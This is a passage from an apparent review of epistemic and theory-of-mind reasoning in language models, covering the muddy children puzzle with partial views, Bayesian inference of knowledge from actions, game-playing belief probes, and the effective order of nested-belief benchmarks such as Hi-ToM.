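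The outcome also depends on the children answering at the same time. If they answered in turn, *b* would already know in round 1, because *a*'s "I don't know" would have ruled out the world in which only *a* is muddy.

In the related Wise Men puzzle, three men take turns saying whether they know the colour of their own hat. They all know that at least one hat is white. The first says he doesn't know, so the other two hats can't both be non-white. The second has heard this and also says he doesn't know. If the third man's hat weren't white, the second would have known that his own was, so the third man can conclude that his hat is white. Four worlds are still possible at this point, differing only in the colours of the first two hats. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) expresses the whole puzzle as a single theorem in a logic of public announcements.

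When every child can see all the others, there is a shortcut that avoids listing worlds. Let *k* be the number of muddy children and *q* the minimum that the father announces. Each round in which nobody knows raises the minimum by one, and everybody knows that it does. A muddy child sees *k* − 1 muddy faces, so she knows about her own as soon as the minimum reaches *k*. That takes *k* − *q* rounds without an answer, and she can answer in the next one:

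> Muddy children first know in round |*k* − *q*| + 1, and clean children know one round later.

With two muddy children and the announcement "at least one", this gives round 2 for *a* and *b* and round 3 for *c*, as in the table. With seven muddy children and "at least four", the muddy ones would know in round 4. Because the formula uses the absolute value of *k* − *q*, it also covers announcements of the form "at most *q*", where the clean children are the first to know.

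### Removing one line of sight

Now suppose that *b* can't see *a*'s forehead but *a* can still see *b*'s, and that this is also common knowledge. The actual world is still MMC, and seven worlds again remain after the father's remark.

| Round | Who knows her own state | Worlds still possible afterwards | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | MMM, MMC, MCM, CMM, CMC | 5 |
| 2 | *b* | MMC, CMC | 2 |
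| 3 | *b* and *c* | MMC, CMC | 2 |

Round 1 no longer rules out CMC. In that world *b* is the only muddy child, but she can't see that *a* is clean, so she would have said "I don't know" there too.

In round 2, *b* sees that *c* is clean. If *b* were clean too, *a* would have seen two clean faces in round 1 and known that she herself was muddy. *a* didn't know, so *b* must be muddy. *a* can't reason the same way from *b*'s ignorance, as she did in the original puzzle, because *b* can no longer see her.

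In round 3, *c* works out her own state using different reasoning from before. If she were muddy, *b* would have seen it and couldn't have reached an answer in round 2. *b* did reach one, so *c* is clean. Only the worlds MMC and CMC remain. All three children would give the same answers in both from now on, so *a* never learns whether she is muddy, however often the father repeats his question.

The formula gives the right rounds for *b* and *c* but the wrong one for *a*. It uses only the number of muddy children and the announced minimum, but with partial views the outcome also depends on who can see whom. A missing line of sight doesn't always change the outcome. If *c* were the one who couldn't see *a*, all three children would know their own state in the same rounds as in the original puzzle.

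The children also have to be right about what the others can see. If *a* wrongly thought that *b* could see her, she would conclude in round 2 that she was muddy. She would be right here, but only by luck, because the same reasoning would lead her to the same conclusion in CMC, where it would be wrong. This is the harmonica story's question of access at a higher level, because *a* has to track what *b* can see in order to interpret what *b* says.

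A procedure that works for any pattern of views has to go back to the worlds. Gabay and colleagues use one like this to mark their puzzles:

1. List every world that fits the announcement.
2. In each world, work out which agents would know their own state. An agent knows it if all the listed worlds that match what she can see agree about her.
3. Keep only the worlds in which exactly the agents who said they knew would have known.
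4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each round, and stop when no more worlds drop out.

Step 2 covers worlds other than the actual one. To learn from *b*'s answer, *a* has to know what *b* would have said if things had been different, and she can't get that directly from a record of who saw what.

### The first large test

Sileo and Lernould (2023), in *MindGames*, built the first large set of English-language problems from this logic, with 400 test cases for each of four situations, including muddy foreheads and face-down cards that some players have seen. They used a logic program to find the right answers. Larger GPT-3 models from OpenAI were not clearly better than smaller ones, and without worked examples the smaller Pythia models did no better than chance. GPT-4 got 14 out of 20 problems right, while two researchers in the field averaged 94% on a larger sample. GPT-4 made a very basic mistake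 on one problem, which stated that not everyone's forehead was muddy. It denied that a character called Robert could know whether everyone's forehead was muddy.

Those figures are now badly out of date, partly because the GPT-3 and Pythia models had no chance to reason before answering. Sileo and Lernould only compared the probabilities each model gave to "True" and "False" as the next word. By 2026, several thinking models made almost no mistakes on the full-view version of the muddy children puzzle, even with ten children, though it is harder to establish how they get it right.

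### Pattern-based and epistemic reasoning

Gabay and colleagues call it pattern-based reasoning when a model applies the usual solution to a familiar type of puzzle. In epistemic reasoning, the model derives the answer from what the agent can see, what was announced and what the others have answered. Both methods give the same answer on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, so we can't tell from a high score there which one a model used.

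To separate them, Gabay and colleagues independently varied the story and which agents could see each other. Three of their seven stories were classics: the muddy children, the wise men, and a version about islanders who don't know the colour of their own eyes. They wrote the other four themselves. In one, a coach gives each gymnast a list of the other gymnasts who have reached an Olympic final. Either every agent saw all the others, or a random grid determined who could see whom. There were 100 puzzles for each combination of story and type of view, or 1,400 in all, each with ten agents.

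The model played one of the agents and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" about its own state. The question always came in the first round in which that agent could work out the answer, so "I don't know" was never correct.

A printed example with partial views illustrates the difficulty. The father says that at least eight of ten children are muddy. Four children know their own state in round 1, and two more know in round 2. The model plays child 0, who sees five muddy faces and one clean one, and is questioned in round 3. At most two children are clean and she can see one of them, so at most one of the four faces she can't see, including her own, is clean. To find out whether hers is clean, she has to reason from the earlier answers, using the grid to check what each child could see.

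Four of the nine models did no better than guessing even on the muddy children puzzle with full views. GPT-4 and Mistral Small 24B got 52% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 48% and OLMo 3 7B 46%. OLMo answered "No" 99% of the time. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the other five, calculated separately for puzzles where the answer was yes and puzzles where it was no, then averaged.

| Model | Classic stories, full views | New stories, full views | Classic stories, partial views | New stories, partial views |
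|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

When agents had full views, replacing foreheads with gymnasts in the wording made almost no difference to the top three models' scores. In earlier studies, small changes of wording had lowered models' performance considerably. The new result rules out the simplest form of memorisation. When agents had only partial views, every model's score fell sharply.

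The partial-view scores are hard to interpret because different kinds of failure can produce the same score. A model that answered yes or no at random would score about 0.50, and one that always answered yes would score about 0.38. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the classic stories is therefore consistent with guessing, but a model would also score 0.50 if it said "I don't know" two times out of three and was right whenever it answered yes or no. Such a model would have left the deduction unfinished but asserted nothing false, which is much less worrying than guessing. The scores of 0.04 and 0.08 are too low for guessing and probably reflect many answers of "I don't know".

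Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception because it struggled with full views too. The prompt told models to answer on the first line and explain afterwards, so a model running without thinking couldn't work through the problem before answering. Opus 4.6 can run with or without thinking, and its scores look like those of a model that answered without thinking first.

### How much the drop proves

Gabay and colleagues conclude that models have limited ability to make epistemic deductions and that they succeed with full views by recognising a familiar structure. They accept that partial views also make the puzzle inherently more complex, but they give this too little weight. The version with partial views takes far more work to solve.

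With full views, a model needs only one subtraction to solve a puzzle, and the choice of questions allows an even simpler shortcut. A muddy child can always work out her state before anybody has claimed to know, while a clean child can do so only after the muddy ones have spoken. A model could therefore get every full-view puzzle right, without counting any foreheads, by answering "Yes" whenever nobody had yet claimed to know and "No" otherwise. We don't know whether any model did this, but because it's possible, Gabay and colleagues are clearly right that a perfect score with full views is very weak evidence of epistemic reasoning.

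With partial views, "at least eight of ten" leaves 56 worlds at the start. The general procedure is then to check ten agents in each world, delete the worlds that don't fit, and repeat. A clever solver can skip many of these checks but could still easily make a mistake. A model that understood how to learn from others' ignorance could misread a row of the grid or lose track of a world, and its wrong answer would look the same as one from a model without that understanding.

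Researchers have run into this problem with story-based tests as well. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores rose substantially when an outside tool parsed the story and tracked its state. The paper argues that if such a tool is enough to solve a test, the test may mainly measure those two skills and not reasoning about beliefs. Sileo and Lernould had a related worry about their own problems, because a logic program solves all of them and few people would say that it has a theory of mind.

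The random grids also seem to cover each agent's view of itself, so some children can see their own foreheads, which never happens in the classic puzzle. A model that overlooked this would misinterpret the first round of answers, because a child who can see her own forehead reveals nothing about anyone else's by saying that she knows. This oversight might well count as pattern-based reasoning, but it is a more specific mistake than an inability to reason about knowledge.

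The comparison between stories is better evidence, because the setting changes while the logic stays the same. With partial views, GPT-5 scored 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones. The amount of computation can't explain that gap. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic stories may trigger misleading associations. The self-views could also be part of the reason, since it is odd for a child to see her own forehead but normal for a gymnast to find her own name on a list. GPT-5 nano did better on the classic stories, and Qwen3 scored about the same on both. The setting clearly affects some models' answers, but not always in the same direction.

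Another way to avoid the problem of difficulty is to make a familiar puzzle easier. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answers became trivial, which rules out long calculations as the cause of errors. All the models it tested did significantly worse on the trivial versions than on the originals, in most cases because they had memorised text from the web.

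The three-child puzzle in which *b* can't see *a* would make a similar test. It takes only a few steps, and in round 2 the familiar formula gives the wrong answer for *a*. A model relying on the formula would say that *a* knows she is muddy, while one that tracked the possible worlds would say that she doesn't. Crediting an agent with knowledge she can't have is arguably the more serious of the two errors. Gabay and colleagues' results don't show how often models make it, because every agent questioned in their puzzles has enough information to answer.

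The drop in the models' scores shows that near-perfect performance on the standard puzzle doesn't carry over to partial views. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from weak epistemic reasoning and how much from the long calculation. It is also unclear how well the results describe the best current models, since all five models in the table predate the strongest ones of late 2026, and no results for those on these puzzles seem to have appeared. Frei found large gains when rerunning FANToM, a different task, so higher scores on these puzzles wouldn't be surprising.

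Some recent evidence suggests that language models also struggle with partial information outside puzzles that involve rounds of "I don't know". *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026) recorded people building something together when they didn't all have the same information. Language models then had to infer from the participants' speech, gestures and actions what the group had come to believe in common. The models had difficulty tracking both the progress of the task and the participants' beliefs.

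## Inferring hidden knowledge from movements and stated goals

Agents' actions are also evidence of what they know. Someone who wants a key and walks straight to the right drawer probably knew where it was, while someone who opens every drawer, or asks, probably didn't. This evidence is weaker than an answer in the muddy children puzzle, where each "I don't know" permanently rules out some possible worlds. People make lucky guesses and take wrong turns, so their movements only make it more or less probable that they knew.

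### From actions to knowledge

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

> P(knowledge state | goal, actions) ∝ P(knowledge state) × P(actions | knowledge state, goal)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to a knowledge state before watching. The second is the probability that an agent with that knowledge and goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms for every possible knowledge state, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1. This version assumes that having the goal doesn't in itself make an agent more or less likely to have any particular knowledge.

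Suppose Dana wants a key, and an observer knows which room it is in but not whether Dana knows. The observer starts with a probability of one half that she does. If she knows, she goes to that room first with probability 0.95, which allows for some absent-mindedness. If she doesn't know, she picks a room at random. Dana walks directly to the room with the key.

```
Two rooms
  Dana knows:         0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
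  Dana doesn't know:  0.5 × 0.50 = 0.250
  P(knows) = 0.475 / 0.725 ≈ 0.66

Four rooms
  Dana knows:         0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
  Dana doesn't know:  0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125
  P(knows) = 0.475 / 0.600 ≈ 0.79
```

With two rooms, the walk is fairly weak evidence that Dana knew, because half of all uninformed people would have done the same. A lucky guess is less likely with four. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times as likely the walk is if she knew than if she didn't, which is 1.9 with two rooms and 3.8 with four. If Dana tries a wrong room first, the probability that she knew falls to 0.09 with two rooms and 0.06 with four.

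Questions also provide evidence of what someone knows. If people who know where the key is ask about it 2% of the time, and people who don't know ask 40% of the time, a question from Dana about the key lowers the probability that Dana knows where it is from 0.5 to about 0.05.

Evidence from several actions multiplies. *EpiAgent* (2026), which trains language models to bargain and play poker, uses a version of the formula with one factor for each observation. Suppose someone hides a new key every day, and Dana is told either all the hiding places or none. If she walks straight to the key on two different days, the probability that she was told rises to 0.78 with two rooms and 0.94 with four. A second walk to the same key would add almost nothing, since she would already know where it was. Each factor must account for what the agent has learned so far, so the observer still needs a record of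 who saw what.

The figure of 0.95 assumes that people who know how to reach their goal usually do so efficiently. A prompt in *UserHarness* (2026) makes this a strict rule for language models: if an agent still believes that something meets its goal, it uses it, so an agent that keeps searching doesn't hold that belief. The rule is reasonable for short test stories but too strict for people, who check their pockets for keys they know are there. If the formula gave such checks a probability of zero, a single unnecessary look would prove that Dana didn't know, and nothing she did afterwards could change that conclusion.

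### False and unknown goals

The calculation can go badly wrong if the stated goal is false. Suppose Dana says she wants the key, which is in the kitchen, but she is really going there for coffee. She would have gone whether or not she knew the key was there, so the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.5. An observer who believes her will wrongly raise it to 0.66 or 0.79.

A deceptive goal can reverse the conclusion an observer draws from the same walk. Suppose Dana wants to lead people away from the key. If she knows which of the two rooms it is in, she will avoid that room, say, 95% of the time. If she doesn't know, she has to guess and will avoid it only half the time. Seeing her walk to the room with the key now lowers the probability that she knows where it is from 0.5 to 0.09.

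An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal has to consider every combination of goal and knowledge, then add up the probabilities of those in which the agent knows. Suppose Dana is equally likely to want the key or to be on some other errand, which could take her to any room. If she walks directly to the key's room, the probability that she knows where it is rises to 0.59 with two rooms and 0.71 with four. The probability that she wants the key rises by the same amounts. An unexplained walk is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than a walk with a known purpose.

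Language models can make some of these inferences. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together with different views of the intended result. For each result the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do, then compares the prediction with what the person has done. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model judges what someone stacking blocks is trying to build. When one move didn't distinguish between the possible goals, the model gave them all the same score. When the builder had put block A on S and C on A, it picked the goal that had those three blocks stacked in that order. Both responses are sensible, but these excerpts only illustrate how the models reasoned.

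Beliefs are harder to infer than goals, because an agent's choices depend on both. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, though not a language model, on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and wrongly believe that some of them are closed. A pedestrian who stops going to a place she often visited may think it has closed. A real person might instead have got bored with it, but the simulated pedestrians have fixed preferences. The simulation also provides the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which the network needs for training. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that any limited record of behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, and that deliberately misleading routes would break the link between where people walk and what they want.

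### Keys in boxes

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely this kind of calculation matches human judgement. Participants watched a player move through a maze to reach one of four gems, without knowing which one the player wanted. Locked doors blocked the way to some gems, and the keys could be in any of two or three closed boxes. Neither the participants nor the player could see into the boxes, but the player might have had an idea of what they held.

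One group of participants wrote sentences about what the player believed, such as "The player is unsure what color the key in box 2 will be." Almost 200 others rated a selection of these sentences from 1 to 7 at several points in each of 20 scenarios. Some judged what the player believed at each point, and the rest judged what the player had believed at the start.

The researchers' model, LaBToM, lists every combination of goal, box contents and starting belief, between 120 and nearly 6,000 in all. It then gives more weight to the combinations that make the player's moves likely. To work out how likely a move is, it uses this rule:

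> P(move | belief, goal) ∝ exp(−β × expected cost)

The expected cost is the estimated distance to the goal after the move, averaged over the box contents that the player considers possible. β sets how reliably the player picks the move with the lower expected cost, and a value of about 2.8 fit the human ratings best. If two moves differ by one step, a player with this β chooses the better one about 94% of the time, close to the 0.95 in Dana's example. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates the English sentences into statements about probability. For example, "The player believes that box 3 is empty" becomes a claim that the player gives this a probability of at least 0.75.

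In one scenario, the player starts by walking away from box 3. People and LaBToM both rated it fairly likely that the player believed this box was empty. The player then finds nothing in box 2 and turns back towards box 3. Both ratings fell for the claim that the player now believes box 3 is empty, and fell less sharply for the claim that the player believed this at the start. The smaller drop makes sense, because the player could have been sure at first that box 3 was empty or could merely have thought box 2 was more promising.

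The table shows the correlation between each model's ratings and the average human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, assuming the player can't plan detours | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, assuming the player knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
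| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The second and third rows show why both parts of the calculation matter. A player who needs a key often has to move away from the gem, so an observer who doesn't expect detours can't work out what the player believed at the start. An observer who assumes the player already knows everything has no beliefs to infer.

GPT-4o needed a lot of help to reach a correlation of 0.52. Its best prompt included a picture, four human ratings of other sentences about the same scenario, and a description of the moves in relation to the boxes, such as "towards box 2 and away from box 3". That description already contained part of the interpretation. With a picture and a plain list of moves, the correlation was only 0.28. GPT-4o also gave high ratings to many sentences that people found unlikely, which suggests that it made too little use of evidence against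 a belief. Like the models in the previous studies of changing beliefs, it did worse on what an agent had believed earlier.

LaBToM had an advantage because Ying and colleagues fitted its settings to the human ratings. This doesn't explain much of the gap, since the correlation was still 0.71 with the worst-matching probability thresholds they found. A bigger limitation is that both language models date from 2024 and neither was a thinking model, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Also, the scores measure agreement with people, who can be wrong about the player.

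People and LaBToM disagreed most clearly about knowledge. In one scenario, the player walks confidently past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3. LaBToM treats knowledge as true belief, so it gave less than even odds to the sentence "The player does not know which box contains a red key." People gave it more than even odds, apparently because the player hadn't yet seen inside the box. For sentences about what the player knew at the start, LaBToM's correlation with people was only 0.31, even with hand-translated sentences.

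The same objection applies to Dana. Her walk is evidence that she confidently believed the key was in that room, and the observer can see that she was right. But whether she knew also depends on how she came to believe it, and she would have taken the same route on a lucky hunch.

Most text-based tests are less demanding than the maze. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) notes that three standard tests, SimpleToM, BigToM and OpenToM, involve a single step and only a few competing beliefs. A model can do well on them without combining evidence from a series of moves, so a high score would be weak evidence that it could handle the maze.

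### What a character would do, and what gives a character away

To infer knowledge from behaviour, an observer first has to predict how someone would act with and without that knowledge. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make these predictions in ordinary stories. The title refers to the theory that chimpanzees, unlike humans, can't work out what others know, but the study didn't test any chimpanzees.

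In the first test, each story includes a fact that would change what a character does, but the character has no way of learning it. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who finds a badly injured person in the brush. Mark can't see this and notices only that the stick hasn't come back. The model has to predict whether Mark will look for the dog or call 911. It isn't asked what Mark knows, so it has to infer that his knowledge matters. The test has 500 such questions, with stories averaging 93 words.

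In the second test, the model reads a longer story, about 600 words on average, and decides whether it contains a logical error. In half of the 1,000 stories, a character says or does something that requires knowledge they couldn't have. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50% on each test.

| | Next action | Finding errors, all stories | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories caught |
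|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69 | 68 | 88 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 57 | 28 | 86 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 61 | 60 | 93 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, version 3.2 | 57 | 61 | 94 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 51 | 92 | 10 |
| Humans | 92 | 76 | 82 | 70 |

GPT-5.4's 61% here is surprisingly low, given that it scored 90% on an older set of very short, template-based stories about where characters think things are. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 scored 57% on next actions with a low reasoning setting and 58% with a high one. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2,100 tokens of reasoning and still chose the action that required knowledge the character lacked.

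The human scores are rough because they come from two annotators and 50 questions per test. The 95% intervals are about 81% to 97% for next actions and about 63% to 86% for finding errors. People were clearly ahead on next actions, but Claude Opus 4.5 may have been close to human level at finding errors.

When Yang and colleagues told the models to focus on what the characters knew, accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points on next actions and 12.6 on finding errors. The best score for next actions reached 85%. The researchers conclude that the models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge, but that seems too strong when a model can score 85% after one reminder. More likely, the better models can make the inference but often don't notice that they need to. This is still a serious weakness, since real situations seldom come with a reminder.

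The question "What will Mark do next?" may also be part of the problem. Stories rarely mention a bleeding stranger for no reason, so a reader might expect Mark to find the person and call for help. A model could pick the wrong answer by predicting the plot. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having annotators check that the wrong option wasn't plausible for other reasons. Open-ended questions produced similar scores, but a model could be predicting the plot there too.

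One of the flawed stories shows why finding errors is difficult. A girl, Beatrice, spends her days helping an old woman in the forest and privately thinks of this as "secret witch training". After she goes missing, the Duke, frantic to find her, uses the same phrase, although nothing in the story explains how he learned it. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all judged the story consistent.

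The formula suggests a charitable explanation. Suppose that, before the Duke speaks, there is a 1% chance that he knows the phrase. Suppose also that he would use it 95% of the time if he knew it, and would come up with it by chance 0.1% of the time if he didn't. Once he says it, the probability that he knew it is about 91%. In real life, a listener would conclude that Beatrice had told him. To pass the test, the reader must instead conclude that the author made a mistake, which means deciding that no such explanation is plausible enough. Reasonable readers could disagree about the Duke, and the annotators missed 30% of the flawed stories.

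The researchers also had models mark the sentences that contained the error, and scored the overlap with the correct passage from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 on the flawed stories. Its score rose to 0.30 when the researchers highlighted the event in question and the passage that introduced the knowledge, and to 0.61 when they also told it to consider what the character could know. With the same help, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 and then to 0.80. Humans scored 0.61 without help and 0.86 with both passages highlighted. GPT-5.4's large gain from the last instruction again suggests that the models often failed to consider the characters' knowledge even when the relevant passages were highlighted.

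### Hidden cards and secret words

In competitive games, players have good reason to hide what they know. A poker player's bets depend on a card that nobody else can see. Everyone knows the player wants to win chips, but bluffing can serve that goal too, which makes the card harder to infer. If players bet 90% of the time with strong cards and 30% of the time with weak ones, a bet raises the probability of a strong card from 0.5 to 0.75. If they bet 60% of the time with weak cards, it rises only to 0.60.

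In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined how well language models make such inferences. They used a version of poker in which three players each received one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest remaining card won. They also used The Chameleon, a party game in which everyone but one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the chameleon tries to blend in. If the possible words are historical periods and two clues are "factory" and "steam", the chameleon can probably work out that the word is "industrial revolution". The others try to avoid this by giving vaguer clues, but a clue that is too vague makes them look like the chameleon.

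The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking them direct questions, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold. They also used linear probes, simple formulas trained to predict the hidden fact from the numbers inside the model just before it acts. They did this with three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and included a third type of game in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions.

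Probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. Some stated beliefs were hardly better than always giving the most common answer. For the fifth fact, the secret word, the models' stated beliefs were more accurate than the probe. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't train an ordinary probe for the word, so they compared the model's internal numbers with its numbers for each candidate word. This cruder method may explain why the result for the word was different.

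These results suggest that a model can hold useful information about an opponent that it doesn't report when asked. For the hidden card, however, the probe had an advantage because it was trained on about 1,300 games with the cards revealed, so it could learn how these particular players bet with strong and weak cards. A model answering a question had to estimate this without that training.

Sobotka and colleagues checked whether a probe might be computing the answer itself. They trained an equally simple formula on the visible game information alone. It predicted an opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, but was no better than chance on two harder facts, so the model must have computed part of those answers. They ran this check only with Llama on the repeated two-player games, so we can't tell how much of the probe's advantage in poker came from the model and how much from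 the probe's own training.

The study also tested whether the models revised their beliefs by the right amount as a game went on. For poker, the researchers gave the opponent's model each possible card in turn and recorded the probability that it would make the bet it had actually made. These probabilities are the second term in the formula, and the ratio between any two of them determines how far a bet should shift belief from one card to the other. The researchers then correlated the correct shifts with the changes in the probes' estimates.

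The correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon, and by round ten in the repeated games. In the repeated games, Llama's early revisions were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. Llama might therefore take longer to detect a change in an opponent's tactics late in a game than early on.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, newer models that could reason before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost all the games, and in the repeated games their revisions deteriorated more slowly. The clearest difference came when the models had to decide which of two types of opponent they were facing. In the simple version, each type favoured one action over the other to a known degree. In the harder version, each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds. The larger open-weight models were right more than 75% of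 the time in the simple version, but less than 65% in the harder one. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the harder version. The researchers' explanation is that the two kinds of round offer an extra chance to tell the types apart, and a model that can write out its reasoning can use it.

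## Second-order knowledge and deeper nesting

In the game The Chameleon, a player who knows the secret word wants her clue to convince the others that she knows it. To choose a clue, she has to consider their beliefs about her knowledge, which is a second-order problem. Splitting this into two first-order problems, what she knows and what they know, often gives the right answer, but it leaves out whether one agent could tell what information the other had access to.

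Three stories about a cake show when this matters. The question each time is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?"

| Story | What happens | Where Amy thinks it is | Where Ben thinks it is | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Amy and Ben put the cake in the fridge together | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Absence | They put it in the fridge together. Ben goes to work, and Amy moves it to the oven | Oven | Fridge | Fridge |
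| Window | They put it in the fridge together. Ben goes into the garden, and Amy moves it to the cupboard without noticing that he is watching through the window. Ben goes to work, and Amy moves it to the oven | Oven | Cupboard | Fridge |

In the shared story, Amy and Ben watched the move together and each saw the other watching, so their beliefs can't differ and a reader can answer by saying where the cake is. In the absence story, the reader has to notice that Ben missed the move to the oven, but can then report what Ben believes. The window story is the only one where the reader has to consider what Amy knows about what Ben saw. Ben saw the cake go into the cupboard, but Amy didn't see him watching, so she assumes he still thinks it is in the fridge.

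A correct reasoner looks for the latest event that, as far as Amy can tell, showed Ben where the cake was. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as placing Ben's belief inside Amy's perspective. The reasoner starts with what Amy could observe, then keeps only what Ben could observe too. An easy mistake is to start from Amy's latest view of the cake, in the oven, and go back to the last earlier move that Ben saw. In the window story, this gives the cupboard as the answer.

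Amy can also overestimate what Ben has seen. Suppose he was standing next to her, absorbed in his phone, when she moved the cake to the oven. She would probably assume he knew, so the correct answer would depend on a move Ben missed.

### Effective order

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, use this way of looking up beliefs to measure how much nesting a question really requires. They split the question into layers by adding one agent at a time. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" has three layers: where Amy thinks the cake is, where she thinks Ben thinks it is, and where she thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is. For each layer, they find the latest event that settles the belief. The effective order is the number of distinct events on the resulting list:

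> *r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

Here *k* is the number of layers, *s*₁ is the event that settles the outermost layer, *s*ₖ is the event that settles the whole question, and *r* is the effective order. If every layer depends on a different event, *r* equals *k* and the question has full effective order.

```
Shared story
  Amy thinks:             cake goes into the fridge
  Amy thinks Ben thinks:  cake goes into the fridge
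  One distinct event   ->  effective order 1

Window story
  Amy thinks:             cake goes into the oven
  Amy thinks Ben thinks:  cake goes into the fridge
  Two distinct events  ->  effective order 2
```

If Carol and Dan had also been in the kitchen in the shared story, a question could nest all four people's knowledge and still have an effective order of 1. Its wording would be much harder to follow, but the same event would determine the answer at every level.

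The absence story has an effective order of 2, like the window story, but a reader can answer correctly by reporting Ben's own belief. You and colleagues treat such coincidences as a separate shortcut, and they acknowledge that effective order doesn't measure the least work needed to answer. A question with a low effective order can still be useful, because to answer properly in the shared story, a reader has to check that Amy and Ben watched the move together and that nothing happened afterwards. But a right answer there is no evidence that the reader can distinguish the two layers.

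### An audit of earlier tests

You et al. calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three existing tests. ToMi (2019) and Hi-ToM (2023) use computer-generated stories about objects that change location while characters come and go. The third test, ExploreToM, was built with the story-writing software from *Explore Theory of Mind*.

| Test | Layers in the question | Questions | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
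|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, 40.0% of second-order questions depend on two distinct events, and only 9.2% of third-order questions depend on three. Of the 120 fourth-order questions, only three depend on four distinct events, and 89 depend on no more than two.

In 54% of the cases where a layer of a Hi-ToM question added no new event, the extra agent had shared the event that settled an outer layer, as in the shared story. In another 33%, the agents had seen different things, but nothing had happened to the object in between. If Ben leaves and comes back while the cake stays in the fridge, his absence doesn't change the answer. This second cause was by far the most common in ExploreToM. In the remaining 13% of the Hi-ToM cases, a single remark settled several layers at once.

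For 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the answer to a shallower version of the question or the object's real location. A model could therefore get many of these questions right without working through all four layers, though it wouldn't score 85% with shortcuts alone, because it would have to choose the right shortcut each time.

The effective orders come from the programs that generated the stories, so they don't depend on the tests' official answers, some of which are unreliable. Hi-ToM includes every question twice, with different instructions, and the two copies have different official answers for 138 of its 600 questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions.

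High scores on these tests therefore need careful interpretation. Lei and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 reached 100% on Hi-ToM with a prompting method that builds each character's perspective in turn. If both copies of each question counted, a model that gave them the same answer could score at most 88.5%, so Lei and colleagues presumably used a single, consistent set of answers. Even so, a perfect score is only weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning because so few of the questions require it.

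### The claim of adult-level performance

The best-known claim about deep nesting comes from Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words each and asked models and people to judge whether statements about them were true. Half the statements were about the characters' mental states, and the other half checked comprehension of plain facts. GPT-4 judged 89% of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90% for adults and 84% for Google's Flan-PaLM.

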